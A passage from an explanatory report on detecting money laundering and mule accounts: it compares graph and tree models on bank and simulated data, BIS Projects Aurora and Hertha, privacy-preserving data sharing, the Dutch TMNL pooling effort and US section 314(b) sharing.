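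*BlazingAML* (2026) searches for predefined patterns, including scatter-gathers and cycles of four accounts, rather than relying on a neural network to learn them. It then gives the results to an ordinary classifier.

Good results on one simulator may not carry over to another. When *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) tested a graph network on synthetic payments from JPMorgan, the F1 score was 7.75%. That can't be a fair measure of what such networks can do, because 20% of the transactions were fraudulent, so a program that flagged every transaction would have scored 33%.

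### Tests on bank records

The innovation hub that built MuleHunter.AI has released five years of Indian retail banking records with confirmed mules labelled. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, used these records to compare graph networks with boosted decision trees. Their graph connects each account to its transactions, its counterparties, and its customer's address and postal code, which other accounts may share. They withheld everything recorded in the last day before a bank flagged a mule or afterwards, so that no model could learn from the investigation.

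The test set had 14,110 accounts, including 373 mules. The last two columns give the results at the alert threshold the researchers chose for each model using other data.

| Model | Mules in top 100 | Mules in top 500 | Mules found at threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph network | 92 | 340 | 337 | 68 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 99 | 281 | 236 | 88 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 98 | 282 | 222 | 58 |

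A bank that could investigate only 100 accounts would do slightly better with trees, but one that could investigate 500 would find about 60 more mules with the graph network. This suggests that some mules are obvious from their own accounts, while others look suspicious only when a model also includes the accounts connected to them.

At the chosen threshold, 83% of the graph network's alerts were right. But mules made up 2.6% of these accounts, and they are probably rarer among all of a bank's customers. In the invented bank with 3,000 mules among a million accounts, a model with the same error rates would catch about 2,710 mules and wrongly flag about 4,935 other customers. Only 35% of its alerts would be right, but that is twice the 17% in the original example, and it would catch more mules.

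It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the network. Ahmad and Deodhar found that letting their model sample more of the network around each account raised its average precision from 0.746 to 0.815, a gain almost as large as its lead over the trees. The trees received 58 facts about each account but none about its neighbours. Ahmad and Deodhar cite earlier work in which trees given simple summaries of neighbouring accounts matched specialised graph models on ten datasets, so including such summaries would have made the comparison fairer.

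The scoring dates may also have made the task easier. The researchers scored each mule as of the day before a bank flagged it, but innocent accounts have no such date, so they scored those as of the day before their last transaction. A model might partly learn to recognise that difference, for example by how long an account had been inactive. Ahmad and Deodhar say the date would be better tied to an event independent of the account's own activity.

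*Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) presents ReDiRect, a method that trains without labels. It first discards accounts that look normal, then builds a community around each remaining account. These communities may overlap because a mule can work for more than one controller. ReDiRect then calculates features for the communities in parallel, such as how much money passes through the central account, and ranks the communities by how unusual they are. It can run again on only the most unusual accounts from the previous round.

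ReDiRect gives each payment a weight to help decide which accounts belong together. The weight is the payment's share of everything the sender sent plus its share of everything the receiver received. If a mule sends her only payment, of $10,000, to an account that receives $1 million in total, the weight is 1 + 0.01. A launderer can make one of these shares tiny by routing money through a very busy account, but that leaves the other share unchanged.

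Tariq and colleagues tested ReDiRect on 385,100 accounts at Libra Internet Bank in Romania, 600 of which counted as anomalies. The 3,851 accounts that its best version ranked highest included 82% of the anomalies, almost the same share that an older and simpler method had found. ReDiRect's top 385 accounts included 37% of the anomalies, compared with 41% for another rival method.

ReDiRect did better on a more serious category that the paper calls "reports", finding 95.5% in the top 3,851, while the best rival found 85%. ReDiRect's percentages for this category are all close to multiples of 1/22, which suggests there were only about 22 such cases. If so, finding one or two more or fewer would change the percentage considerably.

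The time saved for analysts may matter more. For the top 385 alerts, the groups of accounts analysts would have to check were up to six times smaller than a rival method's. Tariq and colleagues assume that each account takes one minute to check, so the real saving could differ. The method also processed 180 million simulated transactions in a couple of hours on a laptop.

The results were much weaker on IBM's large dataset with little laundering. Tariq and colleagues weighted each account by its share of the money in the scheme. By this measure, ReDiRect found 35% of the laundering even when it could flag more than six times as many accounts as there were to find, and 3.4% when it could flag only about two thirds as many. It found 71% where laundering was common.

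### Who decides which accounts are guilty?

Ahmad and Deodhar had labels for confirmed mules, which is unusual. A bank reports suspicious customers to the authorities but usually never learns whether it was right. At best, it hears about some cases long afterwards. It can label the customers it reported, but those labels only show whom its staff suspected. In *Anomaly Detection in Cross-Country Money Transfer Temporal Networks*, Vilella, Capozzi Lupi and colleagues (2024) studied more than 80 million unlabelled wire transfers from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

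Mules who were never caught appear as ordinary customers in such labels, which distorts testing as well as training. A model that finds a ring the bank missed will score worse, because each discovery counts as a false alarm. Tariq and colleagues consider laundering labels too scarce and subjective to learn from, so they train without them, but they still had to use a bank's labels to measure how well ReDiRect worked.

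Simulated data avoids this problem because the researcher knows which payments are laundering, but someone has to decide what laundering looks like. Deprez and colleagues acknowledge that adding laundering patterns to a finished network can bias a test, and they used IBM's datasets partly for that reason. IBM's researchers still had to choose their eight shapes, although they also allowed for laundering that fits none of them. In the larger dataset, about 81% of laundering transactions fit none of the eight, and scatter-gathers account for less than 4%. A detector that found every scatter-gather and nothing else would miss nearly all the laundering in that dataset. Nobody knows whether the proportions in real banks are similar.

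### Payrolls, marketplaces and launderers who adapt

Ordinary payments can form the same patterns. If an employer pays four workers who all rent from the same landlord, and the workers have no other payments, the result is the same six-account graph, and the employer's GARG-AML score is 1. A marketplace that collects money from buyers and pays sellers forms a gather-scatter pattern.

Deprez and colleagues accept that ignoring amounts and timing is a simplification. They suggest calculating the score over short periods and combining it with other information about the customer. This should help with the employer, because workers don't normally send 95% of their wages to one person on the day they are paid. It may help less with the marketplace, which keeps only a commission and may pay sellers quickly. The method also assumes that the analyst can see every payment, but no single bank can.

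To avoid flagging look-alikes in IBM's data, Tariq and colleagues remove accounts with very many transactions or counterparties, which they treat as signs of a legitimate business. On the dataset with more laundering, this raised the share of laundering that ReDiRect found from 45% to 71%. Deprez and colleagues measured how much laundering such a filter could remove. Deleting the ten most connected accounts from their smaller dataset removed 11% of all laundering transactions, but none of those in scatter-gathers. That may only reflect where the simulator places its patterns. A restaurant that mixes drug money with its takings also has many transactions, so a filter like this could remove it before anyone examined it. Neither paper reports how many of its false alarms were payrolls or marketplaces.

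Launderers can also change the shape of their transfers. Tariq and colleagues withhold banks' detection rules because criminals could use them to avoid detection, but the shapes researchers look for are already public. GARG-AML looks for one layer of intermediaries, so if each of the four students passed the money to a different second mule before it reached the destination, the source's score would fall from 1 to 0.25.

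Deprez and colleagues reply that a second layer costs more in fees, and that the controller has to trust more people not to steal. Both points are reasonable, and a network that already struggles to find enough mules would need twice as many. They also suggest that laundering could eventually become too costly and dangerous to be worthwhile, but the fees alone seem unlikely to make it so. If each layer keeps 5%, a criminal who sends $100,000 receives $95,000 after one layer and $90,250 after two.

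## How much more is found when banks' records are joined?

If the four students in the earlier example used four different banks, each bank would see only one of them. The scatter-gather pattern would appear only after someone combined the banks' records.

Nearly all measurements of how much joining banks' records helps come from simulated payments. The results range from finding 12% more illicit accounts to finding three times as many launderers. Much of the difference arises because some researchers compared joined records with a bank's own machine-learning model, while others compared them with simple rules.

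### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is owned by central banks. For *Project Aurora* (2023), its staff simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then added two kinds of laundering scheme. One was smurfing. In the other, money passed through several layers of accounts, and a little was taken out at each layer to represent the mules' pay. No scheme lasted more than 14 days.

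The researchers tested a set of rules and four machine-learning models on three views of this data. In the siloed view, each institution had only its own transactions. The national view combined all the transactions in one country, and the cross-border view combined those in all six.

Rules applied by each institution to its own records found up to 25% of the launderers, while a graph neural network using records joined across borders found about 80%. But these methods differ in both model and data. BIS also reports that the machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. If that was true when institutions worked alone, a better model raised the share from 25% to more than 50%, and joining the records added less than 30 percentage points.

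The benefit of joining records is clearer in the false positives. Compared with siloed rules, most of the models that learned from labels produced about 40% fewer false positives in the siloed view and about 75% fewer in the national view. Suppose the rules wrongly flagged 10,000 customers. One of these models would wrongly flag 6,000 without any sharing and 2,500 with the national view. Joining the records would therefore remove 3,500 of the model's 6,000 mistakes, or about 58%.

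The benefit also depended on the model. Logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features of an account, improved only slightly with more data, although BIS hadn't tuned it for each view. The graph network improved much more because it could use the connections between accounts. A bank that got access to everyone's payments but kept a simple scoring formula might see little benefit.

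### Project Hertha

BIS and the Bank of England tested a more limited form of sharing in *Project Hertha*, published in June 2025. They simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions. About 1% of the accounts were used in 2,000 laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns.

In this experiment, the operator of the payment system, which carries transfers between all the banks, gave each account a risk score. The banks didn't pool their own records. The operator knew only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and codes for the sender and receiver. The banks knew much more about their own customers, including their use of other payment methods, and added the operator's score to their own models as a feature.

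The banks and the operator both used XGBoost, the boosted decision tree method from the Indian test, and both flagged 1% of accounts. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that each found.

| | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with operator's scores | Relative gain for banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
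| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The 12% is relative to what the banks found alone, so it amounts to five percentage points. In a country with 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them illicit, the banks would flag 10,000 accounts with or without the scores. With the scores, 4,900 of those flags would be correct instead of 4,400, and 5,100 would be wrong instead of 5,600. BIS calls the overall improvement "material, but small".

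The improvement varied widely between patterns. The scores helped most with gather-scatters, fan-ins and fan-outs that involved many accounts at different banks, and they doubled detection accuracy for some schemes. They helped less when a scheme used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, which the operator couldn't see.

A better model could help more than the operator's scores did. On unfamiliar patterns, the scores raised the banks' average precision from 0.12 to 0.15. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers also replaced the decision trees with a deep-learning model.

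### Why is Hertha's gain so much smaller?

Hertha compared joint detection with detection by banks that already had a good model, while Aurora's headline figures compare it with rule-based detection. This explains part of the gap between their results, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Hertha's banks received a single score for each account and couldn't trace a payment through other banks, as a graph network could with Aurora's cross-border view. They also had less to gain from outside help because they started with more information about their customers, whereas Aurora used the same basic payment fields in every view.

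Aurora's schemes were also better suited to showing the value of joined records. They spread money across institutions and countries, while some of Hertha's involved few accounts, and one of its ten patterns involved no network. Hertha also had only eight banks, all in one country, so each bank probably saw more of a typical scheme than one of Aurora's 29 institutions did.

The two sets of figures imply very different amounts of work for a controller who needs 100 working mule accounts. Suppose banks check all accounts once a month and close the mule accounts they find. With Hertha's figures, joining records would raise the number he has to replace each month from 44 to 49, which a competent recruiter could probably manage. With Aurora's headline figures, it would rise from 25 to 80. This assumes that every mule account is equally easy to find each month, but in practice an account that passes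 one check will often pass the next.

Hertha gives the better estimate of how much a payment operator's scores would add for a bank with good models. It may underestimate what banks could find if they pooled their payment records.

### Training on one bank's data or on every bank's

Joined records can also help by giving a model more kinds of crime to learn from. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, using five simulated banks. Each bank had a different mix of frauds and 200,000 transactions, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent.

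Researchers trained a separate model on each bank's data, one model on all the data together, and one by federated learning, in which banks train a shared model without exchanging their records. The average F1 scores were 0.643 for the separate models, 0.925 for the pooled model and 0.903 for the federated model.

The separate models did badly mainly because the researchers tested them on frauds that their banks had rarely or never seen. After federated training, banks scored above 0.94 on types of fraud missing from their own data. A large real bank has probably seen most common frauds already, so it should gain less. The improvement also has little to do with tracing split money, because the model learned to recognise individual fraudulent payments.

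Roth and colleagues acknowledge that real banks would differ more in size and would see overlapping frauds. They worked at NVIDIA, which makes the software they tested, and at several companies that might use it, including J.P. Morgan and BNY.

Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported a similar trial with 13 institutions. It described a federated model trained on ten million artificial transactions as "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. That could mean the federated model caught 20% of frauds instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%. Swift doesn't give the models' detection rates or false positive rates, so its result can't be compared with Roth and colleagues'.

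### How can banks join records without handing them over?

Banks can share information while hiding some of it, but the methods differ in what they protect. The earlier example, in which one person deposits $7,500 at each of five banks on the same day, shows the difference.

In **pseudonymised pooling**, each bank replaces the customer's name with a code before sending its records to a central computer. If all five banks use the same secret key, the same passport number produces the same code at each bank, and each sends a record such as "K07 deposited $7,500". The computer can add these up to $37,500 without identifying K07. It can also trace transfers between coded accounts, so the graph methods still work.

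This needs little computing power, but whoever runs the central computer holds a detailed record of everyone's payments. Someone who knows a few of K07's payments, such as her rent and the day she pays it, might work out who she is. BIS therefore warns that encrypted personal data may still count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous. The codes also fail to match if a smurf uses a different false identity at each bank.

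In **federated learning**, a coordinator sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own customers' data and returns only the adjusted weights, which the coordinator averages into a new model. For example, if two banks with equal amounts of data arrive at weights of 0.8 and 0.4 for "money leaves within an hour", the shared model uses 0.6. The process then repeats, often for ten or more rounds.

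The transactions stay at the banks, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them from the weights. Banks can add random noise during training to make this harder, a method called differential privacy. In Roth and colleagues' longer test, the F1 score was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 with moderate protection and 0.791 with strong protection. A dishonest participant could also send back false weights to damage the model, but Roth and colleagues didn't test this risk.

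Federated learning gives each bank a better model, but in the example each bank still applies it to a single $7,500 deposit. The method doesn't combine the deposits, so it leaves out the most useful information for detecting money split between banks. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security*, a 2025 survey, concludes that the method is valuable less for its accuracy than for letting institutions work together privately.

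**Secure multi-party computation.** Banks can calculate a total without telling one another their own figures. Take three of the five banks. Each splits its $7,500 into three random pieces, some of them negative, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for Bank A | Piece for Bank B | Piece for Bank C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's deposit | 2,000 | 9,000 | −3,500 | 7,500 |
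| Bank B's deposit | 5,000 | −1,500 | 4,000 | 7,500 |
| Bank C's deposit | −4,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 | 7,500 |
| Sum each bank announces | 3,000 | 13,500 | 6,000 | 22,500 |

Each bank adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums come to $22,500, the correct total. Real systems draw the pieces from a much larger range, so a single piece reveals nothing. They can also be set to reveal only whether the total is above $10,000.

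The total can still give information away, because Bank A can subtract its own $7,500 and learn that the other two banks hold $15,000 between them. The banks must also agree in advance which customer they are asking about, and exchange messages for every calculation. Searching millions of accounts for scatter-gathers would take far more work than adding up one person's deposits. The total also would not show that the depositor was one of twelve people working for the same controller.

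In a related test during Swift's trial, banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time without giving up their privacy. Swift didn't name the technique in its announcement or report how many accounts the checks caught.

### What did privacy cost in Aurora?

Aurora's researchers first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. The encrypted transactions were too large to process, even on computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The researchers therefore encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. They then compared four ways of working together:

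| What the institutions shared | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (siloed rules) | up to 25% | baseline |
| Protected records, pooled within each country | 60% | close to 80% |
| Protected records, pooled across countries | 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated training across countries | 70% | over 75% |
| Federated training only | below 70% | 40% |

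The graph network found 80% in the cross-border pool without encryption or noise, and about five percentage points less when the pool was protected. The result in the bottom row is much less encouraging, because federated training alone reduced false positives by 40%, the same reduction as a graph network achieved at an institution that shared nothing.

It's also unclear how many launderers federated training found. BIS says it performed slightly below the 70% in the row above, but elsewhere says it found twice as many launderers as siloed rules, which would be about 50%. If the lower figure is right, federated training may have found no more launderers than institutions could with their own machine-learning models. BIS also found that it could miss links between launderers at different institutions, which joining records is meant to reveal.

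### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Dutch banks went further than a simulation in July 2020, when ING, Rabobank, ABN AMRO, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up a company called Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), according to *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020). Together, the five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

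TMNL used pseudonymised pooling. Freshfields' *Dutch banks combine forces to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* explains that the banks encrypted their transaction data and sent it to TMNL, which looked for unusual patterns across all of it. When TMNL found one, it told the banks involved, which investigated further. TMNL began with companies' accounts and had not yet monitored private individuals when the legal problems arose.

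The government proposed a bill to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and extend it to all customers' transactions, except payments under €100 by private individuals. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told a parliamentary round table in January 2023 that this would amount to mass surveillance by private companies. It argued that banks would examine everyone's payments even though only a small share have anything to do with laundering.

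The authority also feared that the system would lead to discrimination and that the government would later use it for other purposes. Someone whom the system wrongly classed as high risk might be unable to get an account at any bank, with no remedy except an expensive court case. The British cases make this concern credible. Ms A lost her other accounts because of one bank's mistaken marker, and a joint system could spread such mistakes faster.

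In a statement quoted in Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet*, the chair of the Dutch Banking Association replied that transactions that look normal at one bank can point to laundering when combined with the customer's transactions at other banks, and that only joint monitoring could find such patterns. The simulations support her first point, but neither side's argument settles how much extra crime the banks would have to catch to justify examining everyone's payments.

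By September 2023, parliament had declared the bill "controversial", which in Dutch practice postpones it until there is a new government (Ministerie van Financiën, *Aanpassing Kamerbrief toelichting AP op wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, 2023). A new EU anti-laundering regulation then overtook the bill. It allowed institutions to share customers' transactions for joint monitoring, but only for customers associated with higher risk or whose risk they needed more information to judge. A Dutch government document, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, compares this with the much wider Dutch bill.

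Finance minister Steven van Weyenberg told parliament that TMNL didn't meet the new European rules, according to Nextens. The banks decided in July 2024 to wind down its operations for that reason (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). They planned to look for a model that would comply.

The European limit makes the pool smaller and can also hide laundering patterns. If the banks considered only one of the four students high risk, the pool might contain her payments but not the other three students'. The scatter-gather would then look like a single chain, which could easily be innocent. Pooling is most useful for finding accounts that look ordinary to their own bank, and a rule that admits mainly customers already thought risky will leave many of them out. The European rule is broader in other ways, since it lets institutions outside banking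 take part and share information about customers as well as transactions.

TMNL doesn't appear to have published how many launderers it found. In *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, Siegers (2024), who worked there, discusses TMNL's impact and the lessons for similar projects. Without a count of confirmed cases that the banks would otherwise have missed, TMNL's four years of real pooling are little help in choosing between Hertha's 12% and Aurora's threefold increase.

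### How far can the simulations be trusted?

Some evidence from real cases also suggests that joining records helps. In the New York peso exchange case, investigators combined reports from many banks, but only after each bank had become suspicious on its own. Ahmad and Deodhar's results suggest that connections between accounts are useful on real data, although their test didn't compare one bank's records with several banks' records.

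Researchers still rely on artificial payments. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) and *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) both use IBM's simulated transactions. Swift planned to use real transactions in its next phase. BIS has also called for trials on real payments, and in July 2025 it asked organisations to submit case studies through its *Project Aurora* web page.

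The simulations are probably right that joining records finds more laundering, because a scheme spread over several banks leaves evidence that no single bank has. Their estimates of how much more are much less reliable. Aurora assumed that every institution recorded payments in the same format with no missing fields, and that launderers didn't change their methods. Real institutions would first have to reconcile different systems, and controllers who knew that banks were pooling records could move to cash, cryptocurrency or a bank outside the pool.

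The simulations also gave the models correct labels, which real banks rarely have. When Hertha's researchers removed the labels, the share of illicit accounts that the payment system found fell from 39% to 6%, a far larger change than the five points the banks gained from the system's scores. A real operator would therefore depend on banks to report which of its alerts were right, which banks often don't know.

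Perfect labels made both Hertha's banks and the operator look better than they would in practice, so the labels don't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of joining records. Hertha also left out company accounts, the only accounts TMNL had monitored, so its results can't be used to estimate what the Dutch banks gave up.

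## What does section 314(b) let banks share, and do they use it?

Since October 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has let American banks tell one another about particular people and payments they suspect, and has protected them from being sued for doing so. They don't pool their customers' payments as the Dutch banks did. American banks seem to use section 314(b) rarely, since about 1.4% of SARs mentioned it in fiscal year 2025.

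### What a bank must do to get the protection

The conditions are in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. A bank first sends FinCEN a notice, which lasts for one year. Before it shares anything, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also registered, usually by looking at a list that FinCEN gives to participants. It must keep what it receives secure, and may use it only to:

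- identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity;
- decide whether to open or keep an account, or carry out a transaction;
- comply with its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act.

So a bank that learns from an enquiry that a company has a large balance elsewhere can't pass the company's name to its sales staff.

If the bank meets these conditions, the law protects it from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the person concerned. It loses this protection to the extent that it breaks the conditions. For example, if a bank's registration lapsed in May and it answered an enquiry in June, the customer it named could sue.

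Under FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), a bank can share information if it has a reasonable basis to believe the information relates to activity that "may involve" money laundering or terrorism. The bank doesn't have to conclude that the activity is suspicious or identify specific proceeds of crime.

Section 314(b) is open to casinos, insurers, stockbrokers, money services businesses and other institutions that must run anti-laundering programmes. They can also form associations, and a technology company that isn't a financial institution may run one for them. FinCEN counted 15 registered associations in fiscal year 2025. An association could run a shared computer platform, but it would struggle to justify pooling every customer's payments, because the rule covers only activity that a member finds suspicious.

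### An enquiry between two banks

For example, the student who "processed payments" has an account at Bank A. A company paid $40,000 into it for an invoice that turned out to be false, and she sent $38,000 to an account at Bank B. The company has now complained.

Bank A knows where the money came from but not who received it. Bank B's customer, a part-time driver who opened his account six weeks ago, has received $38,000 from the student and $58,000 from two people at other banks, and has sent $90,000 of this abroad. Bank B doesn't know where the student got the money. It finds the activity odd, but the driver says he is selling machinery for a relative, and nobody has told the bank about a fraud.

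| Fact | Bank A at the start | Bank B at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The $40,000 came from a false invoice | Knows | Doesn't know |
| The driver owns the account that received $38,000 | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Two other people paid the driver $58,000 | Doesn't know | Knows |
| The driver sent $90,000 abroad | Doesn't know | Knows |
| A certain phone logged in to the account | Knows for the student's account | Knows for the driver's account |

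An analyst at Bank A checks that Bank B has registered, then sends it the date and amount of the payment, the reason for her suspicion, and the ID number of a phone once used to log in to the student's account. Bank B finds that the same phone has been used to log in to the driver's account. It replies with his name and details of the three incoming payments and the transfer abroad.

Bank A now knows the student was probably one of several mules. Bank B knows at least $38,000 of its customer's money came from a fraud, which makes the customer's story about machinery much less believable. The phone is evidence that someone controls both accounts, which neither bank could have established alone. Bank B can also ask the other two senders' banks the same question and so follow the money from bank to bank.

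The $90,000 has probably gone. The enquiry may still save the $6,000 left in the driver's account, and Bank B can refuse the next payment.

### What the two banks must keep from each other

Neither bank may reveal that it has filed a SAR, so Bank B can't write, "We reported this man in January." It also can't write that it has never reported him, because if banks routinely said so when it was true, a refusal to answer would suggest that the bank had filed a SAR.

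FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) explains the SAR secrecy rule for sharing outside section 314(b), and the same rule applies to sharing under it. A bank may share the facts behind a SAR, such as deposit records, the customer's stated job, alerts from its monitoring system and its research on him, even if a sensible reader would guess from them that it had filed a SAR. It must remove anything that shows how it decided whether to file. For example, Bank B could send the list of the driver's payments, but not its analyst's memo recommending a report.

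Sharing doesn't replace either bank's duty to report. If the reply gives Bank A reason to suspect laundering, the usual rules on filing a SAR apply.

The two banks can instead file one joint SAR. While they are considering this, they may discuss the proposed report, including its contents. In a joint report, they could trace the money from the company to the student, the driver and the account abroad. If they filed separately, an investigator at FinCEN or the police would have to find both reports and notice that they belong together. But two banks need time to agree on a text, and each has its own filing deadline, so separate reports may often be easier.

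### The fact sheet of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet. The new one states that banks may share information about suspected fraud, including in real time, while the activity is under way. Bank A could have telephoned Bank B while the $38,000 was on its way.

The fact sheet also lists what banks may share. Sidley's *Beyond AML*, a law firm's summary, mentions video footage, device numbers, locations, alerts and decisions to close accounts. Banks may also share warning signs, such as a customer who adds a new payee and then sends it a large sum. The fact sheet's 2020 version already allowed banks to share video and IP addresses, including orally, and used a money mule scheme as an example.

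A bank may now also warn another institution without any reason to think that the information concerns one of the recipient's customers, according to OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that FinCEN's reasoning starts from the uses the rule permits. A bank may use shared information to decide whether to open an account, and a person applying for an account usually isn't a customer yet. This argument seems strong, because that part of the rule would have little purpose if banks could share information only about each other's existing customers.

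Sharing could help a great deal against a scheme spread across several banks. Suppose the four students from the earlier example, who all passed a fraudster's money to one account abroad, use four different banks. Each bank has a 25% chance of becoming suspicious of its own student, independently of the others. Working alone, the banks will find one student on average. But there is a 68% chance that at least one bank becomes suspicious. If that bank sends the foreign account number to the other three, and each searches for payments to it, they will find all four students, which raises the average number found from one to 2.7.

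Warnings could achieve at most that in this example, and only if every bank sends its warnings, reads the ones it receives and searches its records. In the remaining 32% of cases, no bank becomes suspicious, so no bank has a warning to share. Pooling all four banks' payments could still reveal the pattern in those cases.

Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. A bank that wrongly suspects someone can now tell institutions where she has never had an account, and they may turn her away when she applies. Ms A, the British customer whose other accounts were closed because of Monzo's mistaken marker, found out about the marker, but American banks don't have to tell people that they have discussed them.

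### Would a court agree that fraud is covered?

The statute and the rule mention only terrorism and money laundering. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains that FinCEN applies them to fraud because of how the laundering offence is defined. A person launders money by knowingly carrying out certain transactions with the proceeds of a "specified unlawful activity", and the list of those activities includes many kinds of fraud. A bank that suspects a fraud therefore has reason to suspect that someone will launder the proceeds, even if it can't yet identify them.

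Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, isn't sure a court would accept this. He told American Banker (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*) that the law's protection covers laundering and terrorist financing rather than fraud itself, and "has never been tested judicially". The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet but asked Congress to put clear protection into law. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thinks the fact sheet's reasoning should give banks enough clarity to share, although he accepts that guidance isn't binding as a law would be.

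In 2020, FinCEN withdrew narrower guidance it had issued in 2009 (Debevoise, *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information Sharing Safe Harbor*, 2020). A later administration could withdraw the 2026 fact sheet too. Stipano, however, considers the fact sheet largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier view, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that no rule or law has changed.

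FinCEN's best argument is probably the rule's loose wording, which covers activity that a bank "suspects may involve possible" laundering. Few frauds for money would fall outside that, because a successful fraudster has to do something with the proceeds. The best argument against FinCEN's reading is that it leaves the limit with little effect. The list of specified unlawful activities is long, so if suspicion of a listed crime is always enough, Congress could have let banks share information about crime in general.

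A blocked fraud attempt, such as a criminal's failed login to a customer's account, is the hardest case for FinCEN because it produces no proceeds to launder. The 2020 fact sheet let banks share information about attempted transactions, but only if they suspected the attempts might involve laundering or terrorism.

The dispute matters much less for mule accounts. When the student sends on $38,000 of the company's money, the fraud has already produced proceeds, and her transfer helps to hide them. The fraudster is therefore laundering money, even if the student doesn't know it. Bank A would have a good claim to protection for its enquiry on the words of the statute alone.

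The lack of court cases after almost 25 years might mean that the risk of a lawsuit is small, or that customers seldom learn that banks have discussed them. Both are probably true, but neither helps much to predict what a court would decide.

### How often do banks use it?

FinCEN counted more than 26,400 SARs that mentioned section 314(b) in fiscal year 2023, 48,223 the next year, and more than 65,480 in 2025.

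| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 7,790 | over 6,100 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned 314(b) in a SAR | 1,300 | 1,693 | about 1,690 |
| SARs that mentioned it | over 26,400 | 48,223 | over 65,480 |
| Share of all SARs | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Such SARs per institution mentioning it | 20 | 28 | 39 |

The number of SARs that mention section 314(b) has grown about two and a half times in two years. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of institutions filing them hardly changed, so the growth in that period came from institutions filing more of them on average. More than three quarters of the institutions registered in 2025 didn't mention section 314(b) in any SAR.

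The number of registered institutions is a poor measure of how much they use section 314(b). It fell by about a fifth in 2024, while the number of SARs that mentioned the section rose by more than 80%. Some institutions probably register in case they need the protection one day, and others may forget to renew.

Terrorism prompted the Act, but only about 80 of the 65,480 SARs in 2025 concerned it.

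The counts miss some sharing. FinCEN encourages banks to mention section 314(b) in a SAR that benefited from it, but doesn't require them to. Banks normally file no SAR when an enquiry clears a customer, or when a warning persuades them to refuse an account application. And if Bank B answers Bank A's question but files nothing itself, it isn't counted among the 1,690 institutions.

Counts of SARs that mention section 314(b) can also overstate how much banks share. In the example, Bank A and Bank B could each file a SAR about the same exchange, and then file again if the activity continued. A bank might also mention section 314(b) only to record that it had asked a question and received no answer. The ten institutions that file the most SARs filed about 45% of the total in 2024, so if two or three of them told staff to start mentioning section 314(b), the count could rise sharply even if banks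 shared no more than before.

A low percentage also isn't necessarily a failure, because a bank doesn't need another bank's help to report a shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 every day. A more useful figure would be the share of SARs involving several banks in which those banks had spoken to one another, but FinCEN doesn't publish it. Even so, money in mule accounts nearly always comes from or goes to another institution. Even if every SAR that mentioned section 314(b) in 2025 were among the 2 million marked as money laundering, they would make up only 3.3% of those.

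These figures all predate the 2026 fact sheet, because fiscal year 2025 ended in September 2025. The figures for fiscal year 2026 will include less than four months under it. When FinCEN issued the 2020 version, its then director, Kenneth Blanco, also hoped that clearer guidance would lead more institutions to take part. Three years later the share was still 0.6%, so a clearer fact sheet is unlikely to be enough by itself.

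### Why don't banks share more?

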